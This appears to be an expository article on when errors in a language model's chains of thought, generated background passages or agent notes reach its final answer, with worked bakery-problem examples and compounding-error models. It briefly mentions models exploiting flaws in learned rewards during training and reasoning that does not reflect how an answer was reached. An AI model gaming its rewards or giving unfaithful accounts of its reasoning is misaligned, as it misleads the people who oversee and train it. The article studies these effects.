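# When errors in a language model's intermediate text reach its final answer, and when they do not

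## What intermediate context is and what can become of an error in it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. People often have a model write a page of background, a worked solution or a file of notes before it gives the output they asked for. Such text is *intermediate context* when the same model, or another one, reads it before producing the final output. Some of it is false, and this sometimes makes the final output wrong, though the output can still be right.

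The simplest kind of intermediate context is a background passage. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) proposed a two-step method called *generate-then-read*. The model writes a background document for a question in response to one prompt, then answers the question in response to a second prompt that includes the document. Suppose the question is which river flows through Vienna. The model might write that Vienna is the capital of Austria, lies on the Danube and has four million inhabitants, and then use this passage to answer "the Danube". The population figure is about twice the true one, but the answer is correct.

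A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer, normally in one go. Asked for 15% of 80, a model might write that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12. A *reasoning model* is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning (described below), to write long chains of thought. These chains often include checks of earlier steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, shows the model interrupting its work on an algebra problem with "Wait, wait" and starting again from the original equation.

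Agents are models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner. A long task can outgrow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, so agents keep records. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, which summarizes advice from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents that write notes outside the window and fetch them later. It also describes replacing a long history with a summary that the agent continues from. An agent's *scratchpad* is the notes, summaries and records it rereads during a task, and its *memory* is those it rereads across tasks. An agent repairing a billing program might note "tax rate checked, correct" when it had checked the wrong file. Once a summary has replaced the history, that note may be the only record of the check.

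### Why a model's own text counts as evidence

A language model uses all the text in its context to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The model's own earlier text therefore serves, along with the question, as evidence about what should come next, whether or not that text is true.

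The question usually stays in the context alongside the model's intermediate text, so the model can use both as evidence. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, explain what this implies for different mistakes. A model that miscopies a number from the question can copy the right one again, but a model that miscalculates a new number has to redo the calculation, because the right value appears nowhere in the context. If the miscalculated number appears twice, the model has stronger evidence that it is correct.

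### One wrong subtraction and three endings

Take an invented problem. A bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls and prices them at 2 euros each. It sells 45 rolls in the morning and gives away 7 at closing time. The baker packs the rest into bags of 5. How many bags does the baker fill? A correct chain of thought goes like this:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls baked.
2. 72 − 45 = 27 rolls after the morning.
3. 27 − 7 = 20 rolls after closing time.
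4. 20 ÷ 5 = 4 bags.

Now let step 2 read 72 − 45 = 37, the slip of someone who forgets to borrow.

The model may carry on, computing 37 − 7 = 30 and then 30 ÷ 5 = 6 bags. This is *propagation*, in which an intermediate error leads to a wrong final output. The arithmetic after step 2 is correct and the result is a whole number, so nothing looks odd.

The model may instead write, "Wait, 37 + 45 is 82, not 72. So 27 rolls remain." It then answers 4 bags. This is *self-correction*, in which the model writes that a step was wrong and corrects it.

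In the remaining ending, *silent bypass*, the model writes straight after the line with 37 that 20 rolls remain once the bakery has given away 7, and that these fill 4 bags. The 20 is right, but it does not follow from 37, and the text never mentions the mismatch. The model may have computed the 20 from the numbers in the question without writing the steps down, or the problem may have been in its training data. Either way, the process that produced the answer must differ from the written reasoning, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out about such cases.

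Self-correction and silent bypass are both forms of *washing out*, in which the final output is right although the intermediate context contained an error. Yee and colleagues call it faithful recovery when the model identifies its error and unfaithful recovery when it does not. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a calculation as a graph in which each value depends on earlier ones, and calls a right value from a wrong computation a restoration error. An example is "37 − 7 = 20" when 20 is the correct value for that step.

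The boundary between the two forms of washing out is blurry. Suppose the model writes "72 − 45 = 27" underneath the false line but never flags the 37. Under the definition above, this is a silent bypass, even though the model has shown the correct work. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) also require explicit detection in their definition of self-correction, yet they told the model that sorted their cases to count silent use of the right number as correction. The reported shares of bypass and self-correction therefore depend on where researchers draw the boundary, though the share of right answers does not.

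Natural slips are hard to collect in large numbers, so much of the evidence comes from *planted errors*, mistakes that experimenters insert into a model's intermediate context. Jia and Mu start from a problem that the model has solved correctly in several steps. They alter one step, remove everything after it and have the model continue from there. They concede that no model would write some of the inserted lines on its own, but argue that models in real use do encounter wrong steps they did not write, in tool outputs, retrieved documents, other agents' traces and text inserted by an attacker.

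### Errors that the answer depends on, and errors that it does not

The bakery problem includes a price that isn't needed to find the answer. Suppose the model writes in its chain that the morning's sales brought in 80 euros, when the true figure is 90. The answer is still 4 bags, even if the model treats everything in its chain as correct.

An error is *peripheral* if the answer does not depend on the false item, and *critical* if it does. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (2023) gives a simple example in which A = 1, B = 2 + A, C = 5 + B and D = 3 + A, and the question asks for C. A wrong value for D leaves C at 8. The paper calls this a non-affecting error.

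Whether an error is critical depends on the question as much as on the error. If the problem asked only whether the baker can fill at least three bags, 37 would lead to the same "yes" as 27. Overstating Vienna's population as four million would make an answer about population wrong but would not affect one about rivers. This is a problem for an agent's memory, because nobody knows when a note is written which questions it will later be used to answer.

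Many errors planted in peripheral steps will not reach the final answer, but this shows very little because the answer doesn't depend on those steps. Yee and colleagues therefore altered only numbers in calculation steps that were essential to the answer. They checked by hand that each false number, if carried forward, would have produced a wrong answer, so a correct answer shows that the model did something other than simply carry the error forward.

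### Inherited and induced errors

In the propagating chain, step 3 reads 37 − 7 = 30. The subtraction is correct, but the result is wrong because the step uses a wrong value carried forward from an earlier one. This is an *inherited* error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls it an accumulation error, in which the step is valid in isolation but at least one of its premises is false, and distinguishes it from a native error, in which the step itself is at fault.

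Suppose instead that step 3 reads 37 − 7 = 29. The model has now made a second mistake. If the first mistake made the second more likely, the second is an *induced* error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such errors: much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next token, and a text that contains mistakes is likely to continue with more. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is named after a related effect, in which failed attempts in the context bias later attempts towards similar errors. An induced error need not involve the original wrong value, and could appear in the line about the morning's takings.

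No single slip can be identified as induced, since the model might have written 29 anyway. Detecting induced errors requires comparing how often step 3 goes wrong after a correct step 2 with how often it goes wrong after a false one. The comparison works only if the scoring leaves out inherited errors, so Sinha and colleagues check whether each update is correct given the model's previous value, even if that value was wrong. By that rule, 37 − 7 = 30 passes and 37 − 7 = 29 fails, whereas both would fail if scored against the true value of 20.

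The choice of scoring rule can decide the result in advance. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which each tool computes its output from constants that the model never sees. After one wrong call, the model cannot derive the true values for later steps. Scoring against those values therefore marks nearly every later step wrong, however carefully the model works. A later step can still count as right if it is scored against the value the model actually has. In the bakery chain, a model can recover from an error by redoing the subtraction, because 72 and 45 are still in view. How far this kind of repair weakens the familiar claim that errors compound at every step is partly a mathematical question.

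### What experiments measure

Two measures recur in these experiments. The *propagation rate* is the share of error-containing chains that end in a wrong answer because of the error. Researchers often count every wrong answer, though an answer of 6 bags is much stronger evidence that the planted 37 caused the mistake than an answer of 11 would be. The *accuracy drop* is the share of right answers with an intact chain minus the share with a corrupted one. If researchers keep only problems that the model solved with its intact chain, accuracy starts at 100% and the drop equals the share of wrong answers with the corrupted chain.

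Neither figure means much without a *question-only control*, a test of how often the model answers correctly with no intermediate context at all. Here are two invented studies, each with 100 problems:

| Right answers out of 100 | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 95 | 95 |
| Chain with a planted critical error | 90 | 90 |
| Question only | 92 | 30 |

The two studies differ only in the bottom row, which gives the number of problems the model solves with no chain. In both, the planted error lowers the score by 5 points, to 90 right answers. In Study A it would be wrong, or at least unjustified, to conclude that the model recovers from nine planted errors in ten, because it solves 92 of the problems with no chain. Even the intact chain added only 3 right answers, so the model hardly needed the text and had little to recover from. In Study B the model solves only 30 problems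 without a chain. Even if all 30 are among the 90 it got right after the planted error, it could not have answered the other 60 from the question alone. On those 60, it needed written steps and reached the right answer despite the false one.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls the problem in Study A the question-solvability confound. Garcia says researchers should show, with a statistical test, that accuracy with the intact chain (acc) exceeds accuracy on the question alone (acc∅) by more than some meaningful minimum before they interpret the drop in accuracy caused by a planted error. The same control exists for background passages; Yu and colleagues, for instance, also ran their model with no documents.

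A model that continues from a false step can write new steps, so it may work the whole problem again from the question without saying so. The control therefore does not show whether the 60 extra right answers in Study B came from the model openly correcting the 37 or from ignoring it and starting over. Someone would have to read the continuations to find out.

### Whether to trust the text, and whether to score it

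Readers of intermediate context need to know whether its statements are true and whether they show how the model reached its answer before they can trust it. One can hold without the other. The propagating bakery chain contains a falsehood but still shows exactly where the 6 came from, so a reader who spots the 37 has found the cause of the wrong answer. In the silently bypassed chain, the 37 is also an error, but it did not affect the answer, which is correct.

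The other practical question concerns the *grader*, meaning a person, model or formula that scores an output or its reasoning. Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, separates rewards that a program can check from rewards that come from a second model trained on human preferences or labels. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests. Developers use a learned reward when no such check exists, but it is an approximation, and the model in training can learn to exploit its errors.

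*DeepSeek-R1* shows how the checkable kind works. The model being trained produces 16 attempts at each question, and a program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of 16 attempts at the bakery problem end in "4" and get a reward of 1, while the other 4 get 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. (DeepSeek adds a reward for correct formatting, which cancels out here if all 16 attempts get it.) The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so true steps are rewarded only insofar as they lead to right answers. An attempt that contains 37 but silently bypasses it gets the same +0.58 as a flawless one.

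A grader can also score the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists such process rewards among the standard methods. The grader must then decide how to score a step such as 37 − 7 = 30, where the arithmetic is correct even if 37 came from an earlier error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes this as a choice between judging a step by its local correctness and judging it by its contribution to the final answer, and avoids the choice by discarding everything after the first wrong step. Mukherjee and colleagues keep the later steps and label inherited errors separately.

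A grader that cannot tell whether 72 − 45 is 27 or 37 can judge a chain only by whether its steps are consistent with each other. In the propagating chain (37, 30, 6), each number after the mistaken 37 follows from the one before. In the bypassing chain (37, 20, 4), the final answer is correct, but 20 does not follow from 37. A grader that rewards consistency will therefore score the chain with the wrong answer higher.

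## What mathematical models of compounding error predict

Suppose a chain of thought has t steps, each step is independently right with probability p, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of a right answer is p^t. With p = 0.99, a chain of 10 steps gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps only 37%.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that language models are doomed. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he writes it as (1 − e)^n, where n is the answer's length in tokens and e is the chance that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. He concludes that only a major redesign would fix the problem.

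The formula also gives the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest task about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues are therefore more optimistic. They conclude that gains in accuracy that look negligible on a short test can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish.

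### Constant and independent errors

The formula assumes a constant error rate, independent steps, no repair, and an answer that depends on every step. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the first three and argues that dropping any of them slows the decay.

Whether or not errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all t steps are right equals (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₜ), where eᵢ is the chance of a mistake at step i given that all earlier steps were right. This chance falls at least exponentially as t grows, as long as the error rates stay above some positive minimum.

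Error rates may even rise during a chain, in which case the chance of an error-free chain falls faster than it would at a constant rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the error rate grows linearly with the number of steps because a model's attention to its own earlier results gets less precise. If the rate starts at 1% and reaches 2% by step 100, the chance of an error-free chain is 22%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%. The mechanism is mostly conjecture so far, because the paper's measurements account for only roughly 11% of the effect it needs.

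Error rates can also appear to fall over the course of a chain when they are constant within each problem. If a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate starts at 1%. After 100 steps, 57% of chains are still error-free, and the average error rate among them is lower because more of them are on the easy problems.

If a model completes a task of length t with probability p^t, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate roughly fitted results from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. But METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*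 (2025), reports 80% lengths that are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant rate and concluded that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on. Uneven difficulty could produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025.

### Adding repair

Now let a chain recover. At each step, a chain whose current value is right goes wrong with probability e, and a chain whose current value is wrong returns to the right one with probability r. The share of right chains stops changing when as many go wrong as recover. If that share is a, then a × e = (1 − a) × r, so a = r/(e + r). Starting from a correct state, the share after t steps is

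r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^t.

With an error rate of 1%, the repair rate makes this much difference:

| Repair rate per step | Right at step 100 | Right in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Even a repair rate of 10%, at which a mistake survives for ten steps on average, stops the decay at 91%. A repair rate far below the error rate hardly helps over 100 steps. The repair rate can also vary. For example, an agent that replaces its history with a summary may lose the figures it needs to redo a calculation, and its chance of repairing that calculation then drops to nearly zero.

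Repair also changes what e means in LeCun's formula. If a text can contain a mistake that is later corrected and still count as a correct answer, that mistake never took the text outside the set of correct answers. In that case, e is the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which could be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. The algebra still holds, but nobody can estimate e by counting every mistake the model makes.

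Miranda proposes fitting both p^t and a two-state chain to data on success at different lengths. He expects repair to show up especially where a program checks each step, as the proof checker Lean does for mathematics, and the model can go back and try again. A good fit by the chain would not establish repair, though. With e and r both at 1%, the chain's success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^t, and the mixture of easy and hard problems described above has the same success rate at every length without any repair.

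Running each problem twice would distinguish the mixture from the chain with repair. On very long problems in the mixture, both runs succeed on the easy 50% and both fail on the hard 50%. In the chain with repair, each run has an independent 50% chance of success, so both succeed on only 25% of problems.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to METR's data. Zhao proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated runs from the first of two data releases count against a level or falling failure rate for each of the five strongest models, which is the opposite of Ord's later reading. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. Testing this assumption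 would require running the same task at several lengths.

### Steps that do not matter

If the answer depends on only k of the t steps, its chance of being right is p^k. With 10 critical steps out of 100 and 99% accuracy per step, that is about 90%.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use this idea to make a general objection to LeCun. They distinguish key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge of the world, from other tokens, whose error rate they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. The chance of success then depends mainly on the number of key tokens. If that number grows with the square root of the text's length, the chance of success falls more slowly than exponentially, and if the number levels off, the chance of success does too.

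The main evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite is a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share stays fixed as the text gets longer, the chance of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate per key token, a text of 100 tokens has 9 key tokens and succeeds 91% of the time, while a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 and succeeds about 0.01% of the time. If the number of key tokens grew with the square root of the length, the longer text would have 90 and succeed 40% of the time. They also cite a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy, but that result concerns how much text a model needs to read, not how many decisions it has to get right. They call their account a synthesis rather than a derivation, and say that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on a single benchmark.

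### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely. This leaves p^t unchanged, because p^t already counts a chain as failed at its first mistake, but it changes the prediction when mistakes can be repaired. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, the long-run share of chains that are correct is 91%. If the first mistake permanently raises the error rate to 5%, the share falls to 67%. If that mistake also halves the repair rate, the share falls to 50%.

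*Exposure bias* is one explanation for such an effect. During initial training, a language model predicts the next token of text that people wrote. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes, and it may have had little practice doing so. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the excess errors in generated text and found that they accumulated with length. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts each token on average, did not reflect this accumulation.

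The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a program that errs at a rate ε in situations the expert would meet. Over T steps, it can make up to about T²ε mistakes. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is roughly tε, and one mistake may put it in a situation the expert never met, such as the edge of the road for a driving program, where it keeps failing. Adding tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the number of mistakes.

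The paper that introduced the DAgger training method cites an example whose formula matches the two-state chain with e and r both equal to ε. A learner that copies its previous output behaves this way if a mistake persists until a second mistake happens to reverse it. With ε = 1%, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors were independent. The total grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the learner has trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger provides this training by letting the learner act and having the expert label what it should have done in each situation it reached.

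Later work suggests that the quadratic result is less inevitable than it seemed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. It shows that the number of demonstrations needed can be independent of the task's length if the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, the learner's range of possible behaviours is not too complex, and the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range.

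That first condition is hard to meet for a model of all the text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it fails, next-token training can pick a model whose error grows with length, even though a better model was available whose error does not. The paper also proves that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Exposure bias therefore comes from a model's limits as well as from generating text one token at a time.

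### Disturbances that shrink

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, replace right and wrong with distances. One list of numbers, h, represents the reasoning so far and another, x, represents the question. Each step computes a new h from the old h and x. They ask how far the final h moves if someone disturbs x by an amount δ, for instance by rewording the prompt. They assume that each step multiplies an existing difference in h by at most γ, a number below 1, and that the disturbed question adds at most Cδ. After K steps the difference is at most

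(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × δ,

where Aδ is the largest possible difference after the first step. As K grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches C/(1 − γ). The bound never reaches zero because the model rereads the disturbed question at every step.

The paper's algebra does not support either part of its conclusion that longer reasoning shrinks the effect of a disturbance but does not remove it. The bound falls with K only if A is greater than C/(1 − γ), and by the paper's definitions A cannot exceed C, because the reasoning starts from the same blank state for both versions of the question. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, a process that meets every assumption can produce differences that grow from δ to 1.5δ to 1.75δ, approaching 2δ. A bound above zero also does not prove that some effect must remain.

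The experiments support the conclusion better. Wang and colleagues gave four models differently worded prompts for the same questions and measured how much the answers varied. The variation generally fell as the reasoning chains got longer, and it levelled off when they tested chains of 1 to 16 requested steps.

If the mistake is in the reasoning and the question is intact, the same assumptions do imply that the difference shrinks. After j more steps it is at most γ^j times its original size, and nothing renews it. In the bakery problem, the model would keep rereading 72 and 45 and drift back towards 27. But setting γ below 1 assumes that mistakes fade, which is the point in dispute. Also, two lists of numbers that are a small distance apart can still lead to different answers, such as 4 bags and 6.

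### Voting over several chains

People can also run a model several times on one question and take the most common answer. If each chain is right 70% of the time and the chains err independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with 5 chains and 98% of the time with 25. The right answer can win even without a majority if the wrong chains give different answers. If 40% of chains answer 4 bags and no other answer gets more than 15%, a large vote will almost certainly pick 4.

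Voting can lower accuracy when many chains make the same error. If 60% of chains forget to borrow and answer 6 bags, while 40% give the correct answer of 4, a vote of 25 chains is right only about 15% of the time. We can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. A model with 70% accuracy might have a 70% chance of being right on every question, or it might always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting gains nothing in the second case.

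Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They expect voting to help with slips in reasoning but not with missing knowledge, since every chain lacks the same fact. But their formula for independent errors overstates the benefit of voting. It reduces an error rate e to e^m with m chains, which is the chance that all m are wrong. That fits a checker that can recognise a single right answer, but a majority vote fails when more than half the chains are wrong. With e = 0.3 and five chains, the checker fails 0.2% of the time and the vote fails 16% of the time.

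Different chains can also make the same reasoning mistake. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that many mistakes on synthetic mathematics problems were systematic, and that researchers could detect some of them in the model's internal state before it wrote its first step. Chains that start from the same state probably tend to repeat such a mistake. In Sinha and colleagues' long addition tasks, majority voting only slightly increased the length models could handle.

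The timing of the vote also matters. Suppose three chains each have 100 steps, with 99% accuracy per step and independent errors. At least two of them reach the right answer 30% of the time, which is worse than the 37% for a single chain. Voting after every step would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.03%, and the whole chain would succeed 97% of the time.

### What only experiments can supply

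To apply any of these equations to a real model, researchers have to measure how often it makes a new mistake, how often it corrects one, how many steps the answer depends on, how much one mistake raises the chance of another, and how often separate chains make the same mistake.

The repair rate is especially easy to get wrong. Noorain and colleagues set up a chain with separate repair rates for tool calls that fail with an error message and calls that run but do the wrong thing. They saw no recoveries in 580 chances because, after a mistake, the model could no longer reach the values they scored against. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would also have shown none. The scoring rule also fixed the share of accuracy lost after a mistake at exactly 1, but their statistical fit estimated it at 0.92 for one model and 0.73 for another, with no warning signs.

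Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by planting a mistake, since they then know where it is and can choose one that the model has the information to fix. But this measures how often the model catches mistakes that the experimenters chose. It may be worse at catching its own, because whatever led it to write a wrong number could also lead it to accept that number on rereading.

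## Generated background passages: how their accuracy relates to the answers

Generated background passages let researchers study mistakes that a model makes on its own. A person or a program checks each passage against reference texts, and researchers see whether the answer based on it is right. Researchers cannot choose which passages contain mistakes, so it is harder to compare answers based on accurate and inaccurate passages. For example, a model may write false passages mostly about obscure topics, and it would probably answer questions on those topics badly without any passage.

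### Answering from a passage the model wrote

Yu and colleagues meant generate-then-read as an alternative to *retrieval*, in which a search program fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia and a model answers from them. In their simplest test, the same model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, wrote the passage and read it. The chance that such a method gives answer a to question q is a sum over every passage d that the model might write:

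p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) × p(d | q).

This sum is infeasible to compute, so the model writes one likely passage and answers from it. Any error in that passage then gets full weight, even if most of the other passages the model might have written would have contradicted it.

The table shows how often InstructGPT's answer exactly matched an accepted one. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions. DPR is a search program trained to match questions with Wikipedia passages.

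| Text given with the question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| Generated passage | 28.0% | 59.0% | 24.6% |
| Passage found by Google | 28.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% |
| Passage found by DPR | 29.1% | 53.8% | 20.2% |

The generated passage added 7 points on Natural Questions, even though it contained nothing the model had not already learned. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to writing a passage being closer to the model's training than giving a bare answer, so that it draws out more of the model's knowledge.

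The top row is a control in which the model gets only the question. On TriviaQA, adding the passage raised the score by only 1.5 points, so a right answer after a false passage would be weak evidence that the model had resisted the error.

Generated passages were also easier to use. Yu and colleagues tested a smaller model, trained to answer from passages, on questions for which both the generated and the retrieved passages contained the right answer. On TriviaQA, it answered 86.8% correctly with generated passages and at most 83.7% with retrieved ones. For a question about which city Zeus was the patron god of, the retrieved passage mentions a festival "at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia", so the model has to infer that he was the city's patron. The generated passage states this directly, and a false passage written as directly would be just as easy to follow.

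Yu and colleagues also examined 100 predictions on Natural Questions. Of these, 49 were correct and 29 were marked wrong because of problems with the question or the reference answer. In 12 of the remaining 22, no generated passage contained the right answer, and the researchers attributed 8 of those to hallucination (the model making something up). Asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, the model wrote that a monster kills Will Byers and then answered "Will Byers", but the correct answer is Benny Hammond.

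This is propagation, but the study cannot show how common it is because it traced errors back only from wrong answers. If a passage contained a false statement but the answer was still right, the case is among the 49 and its error was not counted.

### Six measures of a passage and its effect

In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) scored passages regardless of whether the answers were right. They sampled 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker tells another about a topic. The passages came from DPR and from three language models: FLAN-T5, LLaMA and ChatGPT (text-davinci-003). LLaMA then wrote all the answers, whichever source the passage came from.

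Their framework, CONNER, has four measures of the passage itself and two of its effect on the answer.

*Factuality* works sentence by sentence. A search program finds several pieces of evidence for each sentence, and a natural language inference (NLI) model judges whether each piece supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. If sᵢ is the i-th sentence of passage k, and eᵢⱼ is the j-th piece of evidence for it, then

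factuality(k) = minᵢ maxⱼ NLI(sᵢ, eᵢⱼ).

Each sentence gets the score of its best evidence, and the passage gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, though users can replace this minimum with the mean or the maximum. The measure doesn't distinguish peripheral errors from critical ones. With the minimum, the false population figure in the passage about Vienna would lower the score as much as the wrong river would.

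*Coherence* has two parts. The score for sentences is

(1/m) × Σ 1/PPL(sᵢ),

where m is the number of sentences and PPL is perplexity, which is low for predictable text. Two sentences with perplexities of 10 and 20 score (0.1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075. For the paragraph, a separate model judges how well the sentences follow one another. Neither part checks any facts.

A model trained on labelled Bing searches scores *relevance*, which is how well a passage fits a question. *Informativeness* is 1 minus the geometric mean of the probabilities that an older language model gives to the passage's words, so surprising text scores high. A false statement can therefore raise this score. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Chicago" would score as more informative than "Washington" as the capital of the United States.

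The first measure of effect, *helpfulness*, compares the passage with randomly chosen irrelevant ones. If L is the reader's loss on the correct answer, which is lower the more probable the reader finds that answer, then

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − L(with this passage) / average L(with irrelevant passages)).

*Validity* measures whether the reader's answer a agrees with the reference answer a*:

validity = NLI((q, a), (q, a*)).

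The NLI model checks whether the question paired with the reader's answer follows from the question paired with the reference answer. This gives credit for "PRC" when the reference is "China", which exact matching would not. A conversation has no single right reply, so validity there is how strongly the best available piece of evidence supports the reply.

These are the main results on Natural Questions, with models that wrote their passages without seeing any examples:

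| Source of passage | Factually consistent | Relevance | Paragraph coherence | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.8% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 32.5% |

DPR's near-perfect factuality is expected, since its passages and most of the evidence used to check them come from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's passages led to more valid answers, even though about a sixth of them failed the check. Chen and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

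One of their examples, a question about who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", shows how this could happen. LLaMA's passage correctly names Billy Hill but gets peripheral details about the recordings wrong, and the answer is right. FLAN-T5's passage makes a critical error by saying that Irving Berlin wrote the song, and the answer is "Irving Berlin". In another example, a question about precipitation with a high concentration of acids, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, but the reader wrongly answered "icy rain".

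### Testing the claim about relevance

The examples support the claim that peripheral errors are harmless and irrelevant passages are useless, which is narrower than the main claim that relevance and coherence matter more than factuality. The evidence for the main claim is mostly a comparison of retrieved passages with generated ones, and these differ in many ways. A generated passage is written for the question, often states an answer directly, and doesn't break off in the middle of an argument.

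The study's averages fit the claim poorly. LLaMA's passages were slightly less relevant than DPR's and also less factual, yet the share of valid answers was 5 points higher with LLaMA's passages, so relevance can't explain the difference. Coherence might, but LLaMA was also given text it had generated, which might explain it too. On Wizard of Wikipedia, DPR's passages had an average relevance of only 0.09, against 0.53 for ChatGPT's, yet the replies based on DPR's passages were valid slightly more often (61.5% against 59.8%). This is weaker evidence than the result on Natural Questions, because a reply can be true without using the passage.

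A better test is to look only at generated passages and ask which of them led to valid answers. Chen and colleagues report these correlations between validity and each measure, pooled across the three models:

| Measure of generated passage | Natural Questions | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.15 (significant) | 0.24 (significant) |
| Relevance | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Sentence coherence | 0.07 | 0.05 |
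| Paragraph coherence | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Informativeness | −0.03 | −0.07 |

For generated passages, factuality is the only measure that correlates significantly with validity, which is nearly the opposite of the headline finding. For retrieved passages on Natural Questions, relevance correlates with validity at 0.19 and factuality at 0.04. But nearly all of those retrieved passages are factual, so factuality has little chance to make a difference.

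Results for individual models differed from the pooled figures. For ChatGPT's passages, relevance (0.13) and paragraph coherence (0.09) also had significant correlations on Natural Questions, though both were weaker than factuality (0.22). For FLAN-T5's passages, relevance had a significant negative correlation of −0.16. Perhaps a false passage does more damage when it is on topic, because the reader model falls back on what it learned in training when the passage is irrelevant.

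### How much a correlation of 0.15 can show

These tables report Somers' D, which compares pairs of questions. It is the share of pairs in which the more factual passage led to the more valid answer, minus the share in which it led to the less valid one. If there are no ties, a value of 0.15 means that the more factual passage led to the more valid answer in 57.5% of pairs and to the less valid one in 42.5%.

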